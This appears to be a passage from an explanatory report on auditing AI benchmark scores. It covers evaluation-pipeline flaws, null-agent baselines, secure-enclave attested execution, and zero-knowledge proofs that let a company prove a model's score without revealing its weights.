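A pipeline can pass this test and still fail on the secret model. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, a line break reduced Qwen3.6's score on RedSage-Bench to 0.0% but did not affect the other nine models. An auditor should therefore test the pipeline on several kinds of model, including one that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

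The simplest test runs an agent that does nothing, so it needs no model. According to Hugging Face, such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. An auditor could run one through any company's pipeline in minutes, and a score well above zero would mean that some passes require no ability.

### Proving a score without releasing the model

Auditors and companies both have secrets to protect. The company doesn't want to release its weights, and the auditor doesn't want the company to train on its test items. Secure hardware can keep both sets of secrets. Some processors can set aside an enclave, a protected area whose contents even the owner of the machine can't read. An evaluation in an enclave, known as attested execution, could work like this:

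1. The company loads its weights and the auditor loads its items, both encrypted.
2. The chip computes a hash of the evaluation code in the enclave and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both sides check that the signed hash matches the code they agreed on, then send the enclave the keys to decrypt their files.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that contains the score and the hashes of the weights, the items and the code.

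The auditor learns the score and the company learns nothing about the items, provided the code sends nothing else out. Both have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the agreed code. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined's PySyft software has been tried this way with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, on enclaves in Nvidia's H100 chips. The trial has involved only small systems not in commercial use, and they give no figure for how much the enclaves slowed the work. Their scheme includes hardware attestation in AAL-4, a level they consider infeasible today.

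A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that binds the company to them without revealing them. It then runs the model and generates a proof that the committed weights produce a particular reply to a particular prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

To make such a proof, the company's software rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of equations and records every intermediate value. Checking a random sample of those values would almost certainly miss one false number among billions. Many proof systems therefore encode the record so that changing one value alters a large share of the encoded version. If a false value alters at least half of it, each random check has at least a 50% chance of finding the change, and the chance that 40 checks all miss it is less than one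 in a trillion.

The company has to do far more computing to produce the proof than to run the model. The method also needs exact arithmetic, which GPUs don't use, so the company may have to produce the proof for a slightly altered version of the model and then show that this version behaves like the one on sale. An agent may write many thousands of tokens for each task, so proving a whole agent evaluation looks much less practical than proving a few short replies.

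Neither technique shows that the test was any good. An enclave running SecEval's released code would still have produced a valid signature for GPT-5.4's score of 0.3%. The auditor still has to examine the code, and it can do so on an open model before the company's secret one is involved. The hash in the signed statement would then show that the code the auditor examined produced the score.
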